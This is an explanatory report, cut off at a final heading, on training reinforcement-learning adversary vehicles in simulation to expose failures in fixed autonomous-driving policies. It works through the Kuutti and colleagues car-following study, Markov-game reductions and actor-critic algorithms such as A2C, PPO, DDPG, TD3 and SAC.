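# Training adversaries against a fixed driving policy with multi-agent reinforcement learning

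## What does it mean to train an adversary against a driving policy?

A driving policy is a rule that maps what a vehicle observes to actions, such as how hard to brake or how far to steer. Engineers write some policies by hand and obtain others by training a neural network. One way to test a policy is to put it on a simulated road with an adversary, a second road user that learns by trial and error to make the policy fail. The policy stays fixed while the adversary learns. The adversary has no access to the policy's code or sensor readings and can influence it only by driving near it, as another motorist could. If the method works, after some thousands of attempts the testers have a collection of crashes to study and a rough idea of how hard each was to cause.

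### Why ordinary driving reveals so little

The practical reason for training an adversary is that serious failures are rare. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, puts the death rate on American roads at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one death every 91 million miles. Suppose a developer wants to show, by driving alone, that a new policy does no worse. If the policy causes deaths at a rate *p* per mile, the chance that it covers *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the developer needs *n* large enough to bring that chance below 5 per cent. At the 2025 rate, the policy would have to drive about 272 million miles without causing a death.

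In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating a driving policy's safety on the road would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on what the developer wants to show. They estimated that existing fleets would need decades or centuries to drive that far. The time estimate is now out of date, as Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But Waymo gathered those miles in commercial service, so a developer who wants the evidence before release cannot get it that way. Waymo also reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same cities. As a policy improves, its failures become rarer, so ordinary driving reveals less about how it fails.

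Liu and Feng named this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). A traffic situation has many variables (the position and speed of every road user at every moment), and only a tiny share of their combinations is dangerous. Simulation removes the physical danger and much of the cost, but dangerous situations remain rare in a simulator that imitates ordinary traffic. Corso, Moss and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) that random search for failures then becomes inefficient or even intractable. Testers also often start searching late in development, when the system has matured and hardly ever fails.

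This is why researchers are interested in simulated traffic designed to create dangerous situations. According to University of Michigan Engineering (2023), researchers made testing thousands of times faster by surrounding a real car on a test track with trained virtual vehicles.

### The vocabulary, with two cars

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) describes a simple experiment in which two simulated cars drive along a straight highway. The adversary controls the car in front, and the policy under test controls the car behind, which is supposed to stay two seconds back.

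The *state* is the full condition of the simulated world at one instant, including both cars' positions and speeds and how slippery the road is. An *observation* is the part of the state that an agent receives. This adversary receives four numbers: the follower's speed, the follower's acceleration, the difference in speed between the cars, and the time headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed. It does not receive the road friction, so it has to learn behaviour that works on both wet and dry roads. Its *action* is an acceleration for the next 40-millisecond time step, and its *policy* is the rule that turns the four numbers into an acceleration.

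The simulation is *closed-loop*, which means that every agent reacts to what the others do. When the adversary brakes, the follower observes a shrinking gap and may or may not brake too, and its response changes what the adversary observes at the next step. One complete attempt is an *episode*. Here an episode ends after five minutes or when the cars collide, and then the simulator resets.

After every action the adversary receives a *reward*, a single number. It learns to maximise the *return*, which adds up present and future rewards:

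R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Kuutti and colleagues set it to 0.99. With steps of 40 milliseconds, a reward four seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward twenty seconds away for less than 1 per cent. Training with these settings therefore strongly favours manoeuvres that earn a reward within a few seconds over those that take a minute to prepare.

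If the cars collide in the fourth minute, the program has to work out which of the several thousand preceding actions contributed to the collision. *Actor-critic methods* handle this with two neural networks. The *actor* is the adversary's policy. In this experiment it produces the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the program draws the acceleration from that curve, so the adversary keeps trying slightly different accelerations. The *critic* estimates the *value function* V(s), the return that the adversary can expect from state *s* onwards. After every few steps, the program compares the outcome with the critic's prediction. It makes the actor's recent actions more likely in similar situations if the outcome was better than predicted, and less likely if it was worse. It also adjusts the critic to make its predictions more accurate.

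### One test from start to finish

Kuutti and colleagues tested two already trained car-following neural networks from earlier publications. One had learned by imitating examples of driving, and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither learned any further during the test.

The adversary could brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In the first set of runs, it had to keep its speed between 17 and 30 m/s (roughly 60 to 110 km/h), the range in which both followers had trained. Later runs allowed a wider range. The simulator sampled a new road friction for each episode.

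The reward is the inverse of the time headway, capped at 100. The adversary receives 0.5 per step at the intended two seconds, 2 at half a second, and the full 100 just before contact. Because the reward rises whenever the gap closes, the adversary can learn before it causes a crash. If only crashes were rewarded, it would have nothing to learn from until it caused one by chance. Near misses are also informative when training the driver. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports a 90 per cent improvement in an automated vehicle's safety performance with simulation data that better combines near misses and outright failures.

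The adversaries trained in five runs of 2,500 episodes for each pairing of a follower with a speed range, totaling 100,000 episodes, or more than 8,000 simulated hours. The adversaries caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation-trained follower and 16 with the one trained by reinforcement learning.

Finally, traces of speed and headway from the crashes pointed to a flaw in the imitation-trained follower. Whenever the headway exceeded two seconds, it accelerated to close the gap, even when the car in front was braking hard. A developer can act on this finding, which a collision count alone would not reveal.

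Both followers had earlier completed ten hours of conventional testing, behind a lead car with hand-designed manoeuvres, without a collision. The imitation-trained follower had even looked like the safer of the two in those tests. Kuutti and colleagues take the contrast with the adversarial results as proof of how effective the adversary is, but the comparison is not quite fair. In the first speed range, the adversary needed an average of 563 episodes, or about 47 hours of driving, to cause its first crash, so ten hours with it would probably have caused no crashes either.

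The remaining 1,900 or so episodes of each run are better evidence, because the adversary crashed the same follower in roughly one in four of them. Luck does not produce such a change, though a lead car driving at random for the same number of hours would be a cleaner comparison.

### Neighbouring methods

Much of the research on attacking neural networks alters their inputs directly. An attacker might change a camera image too slightly for a person to notice, yet cause the network to misread the scene. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, observe that other road users cannot do this. A pedestrian can change what a car's camera records by stepping off the kerb, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Here, an adversary can change the driving policy's observations only through its actions on the road.

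Adaptive stress testing, as Kuutti and colleagues describe it, controls the simulated pedestrians and also adds noise to the car's observations. After a crash, testers have to work out whether a bad reading or a bad decision caused it. For this reason, Kuutti and colleagues did not alter the observations.

Replaying a dangerous trajectory also differs from training an adversary. Testers take a recorded or hand-written sequence of movements, such as a car cutting in and braking, and run it against the driving policy. The replayed car brakes at a fixed time whatever the policy does. If a new version of the policy stays twenty metres further back, the danger never arises, and the test doesn't show what would have happened if the other car had waited. A trained adversary would wait, because its own policy responds to the current gap.

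In *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) judge fixed trajectories, such as those replayed from logs, less flexible than policies but more controllable. A tester who wants to test two versions of a driver in exactly the same situation will prefer them. However, logs contain few dangerous situations. Ding and colleagues mention that Waymo has therefore taken reconstructions of fatal crashes and randomly varied their important parameters.

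Training an adversary against a fixed driving policy leaves the policy unchanged. It is most easily confused with training the driver and adversary together, usually in alternation, to make the driver more robust. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains an aircraft controller this way.

### Origins

Automated search for a controller's failures is older than deep learning. Kuutti and colleagues trace it to 1992, when Schultz and co-workers used genetic algorithms to expose weaknesses in autonomous aircraft controllers. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, discards the poor ones, and recombines and mutates the rest. *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms* (Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong, 1993) uses combinations of faults in a vehicle simulator as the candidates, and favours those that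 provoke noteworthy behaviour in the controller. Like adversary training, this method repeatedly tries, scores and adjusts candidates, but it adjusts a set of faults rather than the behaviour of another road user.

The idea of training against a learning opponent came from control theory. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya (2005) set a "disturbing" agent against a controller. The disturber learned to find the worst possible push, the controller learned the best reply, and both used one shared value function. In the 2000 conference version, the controller had to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright. It still succeeded when the pendulum was three times as heavy and the friction thirty times as high, while a controller trained in the standard way failed.

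In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to deep neural networks and simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots. Their adversary applied forces to the robot's feet or torso. They too wanted better controllers, but to measure the robustness of the trained controllers, they held each one fixed and trained an adversary against it. This test is a small-scale version of the method this report covers.

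*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) trains an adversary car in a racing simulator to hit the car under test. The adversary is rewarded for a collision and penalized for its distance from the other car. Behzadan and Munir tested two drivers. The first planned by predicting ahead with a model of the car, and the adversary settled on a strategy against it after about 470 episodes and needed 22 seconds to cause a collision. The second was trained by reinforcement learning, and the adversary took about 890 episodes and 51 seconds. Behzadan and Munir concluded that the learned driver was more resilient.

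Kuutti and colleagues were not persuaded, because nothing had constrained the adversary's driving. In the published examples, it came up from behind at high speed, which leaves the car in front little chance of escape and would put the adversary at fault in a real collision. Two years later, Kuutti and colleagues limited their own adversary's speed and acceleration to address this.

### Why the driver stays frozen

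Gleave and colleagues justify training against a fixed policy by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems, such as autonomous vehicles, normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults. A fixed policy may still look like an artificially easy target, since a human driver would surely change something after being forced into the same crash a hundred times, but it is the right policy to test if the deployed one does not learn on the road.

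Freezing the driving policy also has technical advantages. In the formulation of Corso and colleagues, the system and its environment are both fixed, so only the adversary's choices can turn a safe run into a failure. Testers can compare a crash in episode 600 with one in episode 2,000 because both involve the same driver. Freezing the driver also leaves only one agent learning, which simplifies the mathematics and gives the adversary a steady target. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) recounts from earlier work that when both sides learn at once, training can become unstable and fail to converge even in simple settings.

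The 11,227 collisions in simulation do not measure how often that follower would crash in traffic, because nobody on a real road spends 200 hours learning how to wreck one particular car. The adversary can still be useful without resembling a likely motorist. Gleave and colleagues recommend adversarial policies for finding unexpected failures even where no one intends harm. The follower that accelerates towards a braking car would do so whether the driver ahead was inattentive or hostile.

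The driving policy stays fixed only until the next software release. After that, the collected crashes come from a policy that is no longer in use. Testers can replay them against the new version to check whether the old faults are gone, but to look for new faults they have to train another adversary from scratch.

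## Is this a multi-agent problem if the driver never learns?

The car-following test by Kuutti and colleagues has two cars, but only one learns. Whether such a test is a multi-agent problem depends on how many adversaries there are and whether one program controls them all. The distinction matters in practice because some single-agent methods are guaranteed to converge on a good answer, and those guarantees mostly fail when several agents learn at once.

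### The Markov game

A *Markov game*, which game theorists call a stochastic game, is a model of several agents who act in a shared, changing state, each with its own reward. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Gleave and colleagues use the two-player version, with an adversary α and a policy under test ν. It consists of:

- a set S of states
- a set of actions for each player, A_α and A_ν
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the players take actions a_α and a_ν in state s
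- a reward function for each player, R_α and R_ν

The players act simultaneously, so neither knows the other's current choice, and each tries to maximise its own discounted return. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. In the car-following test, T is the simulator's physics.

A Markov game with only one player is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning.

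### Folding the driver into the world

Suppose the driver follows a fixed policy π_ν(a_ν | s), which gives the probability of each of its actions in state s. To find out where an adversary's action leads, take each action the driver might choose, weight its outcome by its probability, and add up the results:

T_α(s′ | s, a_α) = Σ π_ν(a_ν | s) · T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν), summed over all a_ν

The driver's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. Averaging the adversary's reward in the same way gives a function R′_α that doesn't depend on the driver's action either. The resulting process (S, A_α, T_α, R′_α) has one agent, so it is an MDP. Gleave and colleagues derive this MDP by sampling the driver's action. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes out the sum and adds that the optimal policy in the reduced problem is a *best response*, the strategy that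 does best against this particular driver.

The driver's own reward R_ν also drops out, so the reduction works even for a driver that has no reward, such as the hand-written rules that Wachi (2019) tested in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*.

For example, at one step the adversary is in the next lane, slightly ahead, and drifting towards the line. The driver observes this and brakes in time with probability 0.9, and too late otherwise. At the same moment, the adversary either completes the cut-in or drops back.

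| | Driver brakes in time (0.9) | Driver brakes too late (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary cuts in | no crash | crash |
| Adversary drops back | no crash | no crash |

The probability of a crash is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 after cutting in and 0 after dropping back. If the adversary gets a reward of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, cutting in has an expected reward of 0.1 and is the best response. The numbers would be the same if the driver always braked in time but the car slid on ice and crashed one time in ten. Whether the driver or the ice causes the crashes matters to the testers, who can fix only the driver, but it doesn't change what the adversary should do.

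The adversary isn't given the figure of 0.1. Gleave and colleagues point out that even if it knew the simulator's physics perfectly, it wouldn't know T_α, because T_α includes the driver's policy, which the adversary can't inspect. It has to learn from repeated attempts, so the problem calls for reinforcement learning and not just planning.

It can still help to model the driver separately. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) makes the same reduction, but also trains a model to imitate the policy under attack. Passing what this model has learned to the adversary produces a better adversarial policy.

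### Drivers that remember and drivers that learn

The sum above assumes that the driver's action probabilities depend only on the current state. Suppose the driver becomes cautious after a near miss and from then on brakes in time with probability 0.99. The cars may have the same positions and speeds at the adversary's second attempt as at the first, but the chance of a crash has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. An adversary that observes only positions and speeds will learn an average of these two chances, which is wrong for both attempts.

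If the driver has memory, the problem is still an MDP as long as the state includes that memory and the adversary can observe or infer it. Garrido-Merchán's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, copying the learner's previous move. It remembers only that move, which the learner knows, so the problem has two states. With a discount factor of 0.6, the best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. If the opponent is about to cooperate, this earns a discounted total of 7.81, compared with 7.5 for constant cooperation and 6.5 for constant defection.

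If the adversary can't observe the driver's memory, it faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Its best action may then depend on the whole history, so it may need a memory of its own. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that a fixed opponent with unlimited memory can reproduce any POMDP. In the proof, the learner acts first, then the opponent uses the history to pick the observation that the POMDP would have produced, and the game's rules turn that choice into the next state. Learning against a fixed opponent can therefore be as hard as learning in any POMDP, which is very hard in the worst case.

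Nobody designs a driving policy to be a puzzle of this kind, and the problem may be mild in practice. Gleave and colleagues write the policy under attack as a function of the current state, but in three of their four games the policies are LSTMs, neural networks that carry memory from one step to the next. Their adversaries still learned to beat most of the policies they attacked.

A driver that keeps learning causes a different difficulty. If training raises its chance of braking in time from 0.9 to 0.98, the adversary's estimate of a 0.1 chance of failure is out of date. T_α now changes during training, and Garrido-Merchán notes that the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, does not apply. One could treat the driver's changing parameters as a hidden part of the state, but for a neural network that part would be very large.

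### When several adversaries learn

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains teams of attackers against fixed teams in simulated games such as predator-prey. It proves that once the victims' policies are fixed, only the attackers' joint behaviour determines how the state changes. The victims become part of the transition function, as the single driver did. The problem is still a *partially observable Markov game* among the attackers, because each has its own observations and chooses its own actions.

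The problem is still multi-agent if there are two or more adversaries, because each adversary's environment includes the others, which are still learning. Freezing the driver removes only one source of change from that environment.

How the adversaries are rewarded determines what kind of game they play. If they all always receive the same reward, the game is cooperative and has a best joint policy. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, come close to this case. They train up to three attackers that share one policy network and one reward function, and each attacker observes the five vehicles nearest to it. All the attackers try to make the driver under test collide, no matter which car it hits. Their rewards can still differ slightly, because the function also penalises each attacker for its own abrupt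 manoeuvres.

Against one learned driver on a simulated highway, the attack success rate rose from 14 per cent with one attacker to 28 per cent with two and 58 per cent with three. Against another driver, it rose only from 1.9 to 3.7 per cent. These figures don't isolate the effect of cooperation, since three attackers would get in a driver's way more than one would, even if they ignored each other.

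Wachi's version also gives each adversary its own goal. In the driving experiment, an adversary earns a personal reward for keeping to its lane and arriving quickly, plus an adversarial reward if the driver under test fails. This makes the game *general-sum*, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. An adversary might do best by driving straight to its destination and leaving another to cause the crash. Generally, no joint policy is then best for everyone, so it is natural to look for an *equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no adversary gains by changing its own policy alone.

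Adversaries that share a goal can still do worse when each has only its own observations. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two rescuers and a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the correct door 80 per cent of the time. The pair scores 10 if both choose the correct door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and −20 if they split up. A planner who sees both signals can send both rescuers through the same door, and scores 6 on average. Rescuers who each follow their own signal split up 32 per cent of the time and average −0.4. They would do better to ignore the signals and agree on a door beforehand, which averages 0. If the penalty for splitting up were only 2 points, following the signals would average 5.36, close to the planner's 6. Adversaries that have to squeeze a driver from two sides at exactly the right moment are closer to the case with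 the 20-point penalty.

### One controller for all the cars

A tester can avoid a game among the adversaries by having one program control all of them. This central controller observes the full state, chooses a joint action for all the adversaries, and receives one reward. If the driver is fixed and memoryless, its policy becomes part of the transition function, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. If the adversaries have individual goals, the tester must first combine them into a single reward.

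The drawback of using a single controller for all the attacking cars is the number of joint actions. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, each attacker can accelerate, slow down, change lanes to the left or right, or do nothing. With three cars there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, and with ten there are almost 9.8 million. If each car has its own controller, each controller chooses among only five actions.

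Ma and colleagues say that fully central control is optimal in theory but needs reliable communication and suffers from the "curse of dimensionality", their term for this growth. A tester who runs all the adversaries in one simulator has no communication problem, so the growth is the main drawback. A network can avoid listing all 125 combinations by choosing one action per car from the same view of the whole scene. This shortens its output, but it must still learn which combinations work.

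Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) formulate their driving tests this way in *ScenePilot*. A single "scenario policy" receives the state of the driver under test, the surrounding vehicles, the route and the map, and chooses a joint action for all the other vehicles. The driver under test follows a fixed policy, which Ruan and colleagues treat as part of the transition function. The scenario policy is rewarded for putting the driver at risk and for keeping the situation physically survivable.

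Their experiments are more modest than the formulation, because the scenario policy is trained to steer one main adversarial car. In another test, at a left turn across oncoming traffic, they added 30 or 50 other cars, but the simulator's standard traffic software drove those. The average collision rate hardly changed, from 0.89 to 0.91. The results therefore give little evidence of whether one controller could learn to coordinate many adversaries.

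### What the name describes

All of these tests can fairly be called multi-agent simulations because several agents share the road, but the learning is multi-agent only when two or more adversaries learn to act on separate observations. With one adversary or a central controller, it is single-agent reinforcement learning, and the fixed driver is part of the environment. Researchers use both forms, and *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a single framework for single-agent and multi-agent training of the surrounding vehicles.

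The original two-player game still matters for interpreting a lone adversary's results. Gleave and colleagues restrict their experiments to *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, an optimal policy guarantees its player a certain average result whatever the opponent does, so an adversary that pushes the result below that level has found a weakness. Driving offers no such guarantee because road users depend on each other's cooperation, and Gleave and colleagues note that in games of this kind even an optimal policy may be exploitable. For example, an adversary can swerve across the centre line and hit a driver who has done nothing wrong. In the reduced problem, the adversary earns the same reward for that crash as for one that exposes a real fault, unless the testers design the reward to distinguish between them.

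## How does a single adversary learn to make a driver crash?

With one adversary and a fixed driver, testers can use any standard single-agent algorithm. Kuutti and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which derives from a method in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that runs many copies of the learner in parallel. Their car-following test has only four inputs and one output, so a reader can follow a single update by hand.

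### The networks and the reward

In the actor, the four inputs pass through three layers of 50 units and then a small LSTM layer, which has memory. The actor outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of the bell curve for the lead car's acceleration. Its memory could in principle let it learn how slippery the road is from how the follower has responded so far. The critic has two layers of 50 units and no memory, and it outputs only V(s).

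The reward at each step is:

r = min(1 / headway, 100)

The headway reward reaches its cap of 100 at a headway of 0.01 seconds, which is a gap of 25 centimetres at 25 m/s. The adversary gets no separate bonus for a collision.

Without the bonus, a gentle collision earns the adversary more than a violent one, and a violent one earns about as much as being tailgated indefinitely. If the follower stays two seconds behind indefinitely, the adversary's discounted return is 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. If it stays half a second behind, the return is 200. If the follower starts half a second behind at 25 m/s and runs into the adversary at a closing speed of 8 m/s, the return is roughly 300 by the time the crash ends the episode. At a closing speed of 16 m/s, the return is only about 200, because the gap disappears in half the time. The adversaries learned to cause crashes anyway, probably because a follower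 that aims for two seconds doesn't tailgate for long.

### One update, step by step

The *advantage* of an action measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. The program adds up the next *n* rewards, adds the critic's estimate for the state reached after them, and subtracts its estimate for the starting state:

A(s_t, a_t) ≈ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r_{t+n−1} + γⁿ V(s_{t+n}) − V(s_t)

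Suppose the critic's estimate for the current state is 60. The adversary brakes, the next three rewards are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the critic's estimate for the state after those three steps is 65. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is 0.6 + 0.69 + 0.78 + 63.07 − 60, or about 5.1, so braking turned out better than estimated.

The program then adjusts each network to reduce a *loss*, a number that is lower when the network does its job better. The critic's loss is the squared advantage:

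L_v = A(s_t, a_t)²

In the example this is about 26, and the program reduces it by raising V(s_t) from 60 towards 65.1. The actor's loss has two terms:

L_π = −log π(a_t | s_t) · A(s_t, a_t) − β H(π(s_t))

In the first term, π(a_t | s_t) is the probability density that the actor gave to the acceleration it chose. If the advantage is positive, making that acceleration more likely lowers the loss. For example, if the bell curve had its mean at −1 m/s² and the program drew −3 m/s², an advantage of 5.1 would move the mean towards −3, so the lead car would brake harder in similar situations. An advantage of −5.1 would move the mean the other way. The curve also widens if a successful action lay more than one standard deviation from the mean, and narrows if it lay closer.

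The second term contains the *entropy* H, which measures how spread out the actor's choices are. For a bell curve,

H = ½ (log(2πσ²) + 1)

where π is the ordinary circle constant. A wider curve has more entropy and therefore a lower loss, which encourages the adversary to keep trying different accelerations. Kuutti and colleagues set the weight β to only 0.0001. Narrowing the curve to a tenth of its width reduces H by 2.3, which raises the loss by 0.00023. Next to an advantage of 5, that is negligible. The weak entropy term may be one reason why each of their training runs settled on a single kind of behaviour.

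The critic also had a learning rate a hundred times higher than the actor's. This makes sense because every change to the actor depends on the critic's estimates.

### What happened to the two followers

The lead car drove in four speed ranges. For each follower and range, the table gives averages over the five runs of 2,500 episodes.

| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Imitation-trained: collisions | Imitation-trained: first collision | Reinforcement-trained: collisions | Reinforcement-trained: first collision |
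|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | 486.6 | episode 563 | 0 | none |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | episode 245 | 0 | none |
| 17–35 | 315.2 | episode 1,031 | 1.2 | episode 2,451 |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | episode 579 | 2.0 | episode 922 |

Low speeds helped the adversary against the imitation-trained follower. It caused two and a half times as many crashes with a speed range of 12–30 m/s as with the equally wide range of 17–35 m/s. One possible reason is that a two-second headway is only 24 metres at 12 m/s, compared with 70 metres at 35 m/s. The reinforcement-trained follower crashed only when the lead car could go faster than 30 m/s, the top speed in that follower's training range. With a range of 17–35 m/s, its first crash came on average in the last 50 episodes, so a slightly shorter test would probably have recorded none.

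Kuutti and colleagues describe how two of the adversaries caused their crashes. One kept speeding up and slowing down until the follower was accelerating hard towards it, then braked as hard as it could. The other slowed down until both cars were moving slowly, accelerated to its maximum speed, and braked once the follower was chasing it. Both exploited the imitation-trained follower's tendency to accelerate to close any gap of more than two seconds.

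This follower had not learned to respond properly to the difference in speed, even though that difference is one of its inputs. In the first speed range, the road also had enough grip for the follower to avoid a collision. A follower at 30 m/s, two seconds behind a car doing 17 m/s, can avoid one by braking at about 1.4 m/s², and even the slipperiest simulated road allows nearly 4 m/s².

In the earlier ten-hour test, this follower had looked safer because it never came closer to the lead car than 23.8 metres or 1.74 seconds, while the other follower came within 7.8 metres and 1.11 seconds. The lead car in that test also made emergency manoeuvres, with the same limits on acceleration and a similar range of road friction. But its manoeuvres did not depend on what the follower was doing, so it would have braked at the worst moment only by chance.

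### Learning from a crash once

A2C is an *on-policy* algorithm, so it learns only from experience produced by the current policy. After each update, the program discards that experience and collects more. A crash that happens once in 2,000 episodes therefore affects only one update to the actor. The headway reward reduces this problem because near misses also earn reward.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the other common on-policy choice, limits how far one update can change the actor. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) uses the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one:

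L = E[ min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

Training maximises L. With ε = 0.2, once an action with a positive advantage has become 20 per cent more likely, making it likelier still doesn't increase L. This prevents one lucky crash from undoing everything else the adversary has learned, but it also limits how much the adversary can learn from that crash in one update.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Adversarial Lane-Change Scenario*, modify the limit for this reason. They keep 1 per cent of the slope beyond the limit, so an action that has already become much more likely still has a small effect on training. They also reset the last layers of the network from time to time, because a network can adapt too strongly to its earliest experience and learn too little from later experience.

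On-policy learning is not much of a disadvantage when the driver fails often. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO adversary against a rule-based driver for at most 500 episodes. In 2,000 simulations, the adversary hit the driver under test 62.84 per cent of the time. When they also rewarded the adversary for driving like a human, the collision rate was 42.17 per cent.

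### Learning from a crash many times

*Off-policy* algorithms can learn from the experience of older versions of the adversary. They store each step's state, action, reward and next state in a *replay buffer*. Each update uses a random batch from the buffer, so the program can learn from the same crash hundreds of times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020) describes the buffer as a cache of limited size that drops its oldest entries when full. If the buffer is too small, it can therefore lose crashes from early in training.

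Reusing old experience works here because the driver is fixed. A stored step records how the driver responded in a certain situation, and the driver would still respond to that situation with the same probabilities. If the driver were learning too, the buffer would fill up with responses the driver might no longer give.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is the oldest of the three off-policy actor-critic methods that researchers commonly use. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the actor afterwards. The program trains this critic towards the target

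y = r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′))

where μ(s′) is the action that the actor would choose in the next state. The actor outputs one definite action, with no bell curve. To improve it, the program works out whether slightly more or less acceleration would increase Q, and adjusts the actor in that direction. Since the actor always gives the same answer in the same state, exploration has to come from random noise added to its actions.

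Behzadan and Munir used DDPG in 2018 for what was probably the first benchmark of this kind. They chose it because steering and acceleration are continuous, and splitting them into separate commands would have produced too many combinations for simpler algorithms. Their adversary received a reward of 200 for a collision, minus its distance from the other car.

Besides the ramming from behind that Kuutti and colleagues criticised, the benchmark has another weakness, which is that Behzadan and Munir's several measures of a driver's safety give conflicting results. The learned driver lasted longer before a collision than the driver that planned ahead, but the adversary also earned a higher return against it, 15,400 compared with 13,900. They therefore call the learned driver "more resilient but less robust". At 200 per collision, a return of 13,900 requires at least 70 rewarded steps, so the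 adversary apparently kept collecting the reward while it stayed in contact with the other car. If so, the return mostly measures how long it could keep pushing.

DDPG's critic tends to overestimate the value of actions, because random errors make some actions look better than they are and the actor learns to choose those actions. An adversary might keep repeating a swerve that the critic overrates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced twin delayed DDPG (TD3), which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the action in the target, so that a narrow spike in one critic's estimates has less influence.

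Soft actor-critic (SAC) returns to sampling actions at random. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, train the actor to maximise reward and entropy together, or "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". A2C's entropy term covers only the current step, but SAC includes entropy in the return, so the actor also learns to favour situations in which it will have several good options later. An adversary that has not yet caused a crash is therefore still rewarded for varying its manoeuvres. Haarnoja and colleagues also found that SAC performs very similarly across random seeds, which helps testers compare two drivers when they can do only a few runs.

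### When almost everything in the buffer is a safe drive

A replay buffer alone does not solve the problem of rare failures. Suppose it holds 100,000 steps, of which 200 come from episodes that ended in a crash. Only about one in ten random batches of 50 steps will contain any of those 200.

Wachi therefore split the buffer into episodes in which the driver failed and episodes in which it succeeded, and drew a set share of each batch from each part. Kang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ECSAS*, did the same with TD3. Their adversary chose the speeds, distances and other details of a five-step overtaking manoeuvre, and half of each batch of 50 came from episodes with a collision. The collision rate fell when they removed the split.

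If the driver or the simulator behaves randomly, the method can make the critic overestimate the chance of a crash. Suppose cutting in causes a crash one time in ten. If half the cut-ins in every batch come from crashes, the critic learns that cutting in causes a crash half the time. It overrates other risky manoeuvres too, so the adversary may still choose the right one, but the critic's estimates are not reliable as probabilities of failure. Wachi lets the batch shares depend on the episode number, so testers could return to natural proportions as crashes become more common.

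*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a more recent TD3 adversary. The researchers first trained a driver with PPO among rule-based cars on a simulated four-lane highway. They then froze the driver's policy and trained an adversary, which received 1 if only the driver crashed, 0.5 if both cars did, −1 if only the adversary did, and 0 otherwise. The adversary gets no credit for nearly causing a crash, so stored examples of crashes are especially useful for training. The researchers chose TD3 partly for its replay buffer, which stores past experience, and balanced the training data with episodes in which the driver had failed.

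Their evidence is weaker than that of Kuutti and colleagues, because they report that the driver's total reward fell when the adversary was present but give no collision rate. The driver also earned rewards for going fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, so its total could have fallen because it slowed down or changed lanes to avoid a crash. They also don't explain how they converted TD3's continuous output into the simulator's five commands: change lanes left, change lanes right, speed up, slow down, and do nothing.

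### How much the algorithm matters

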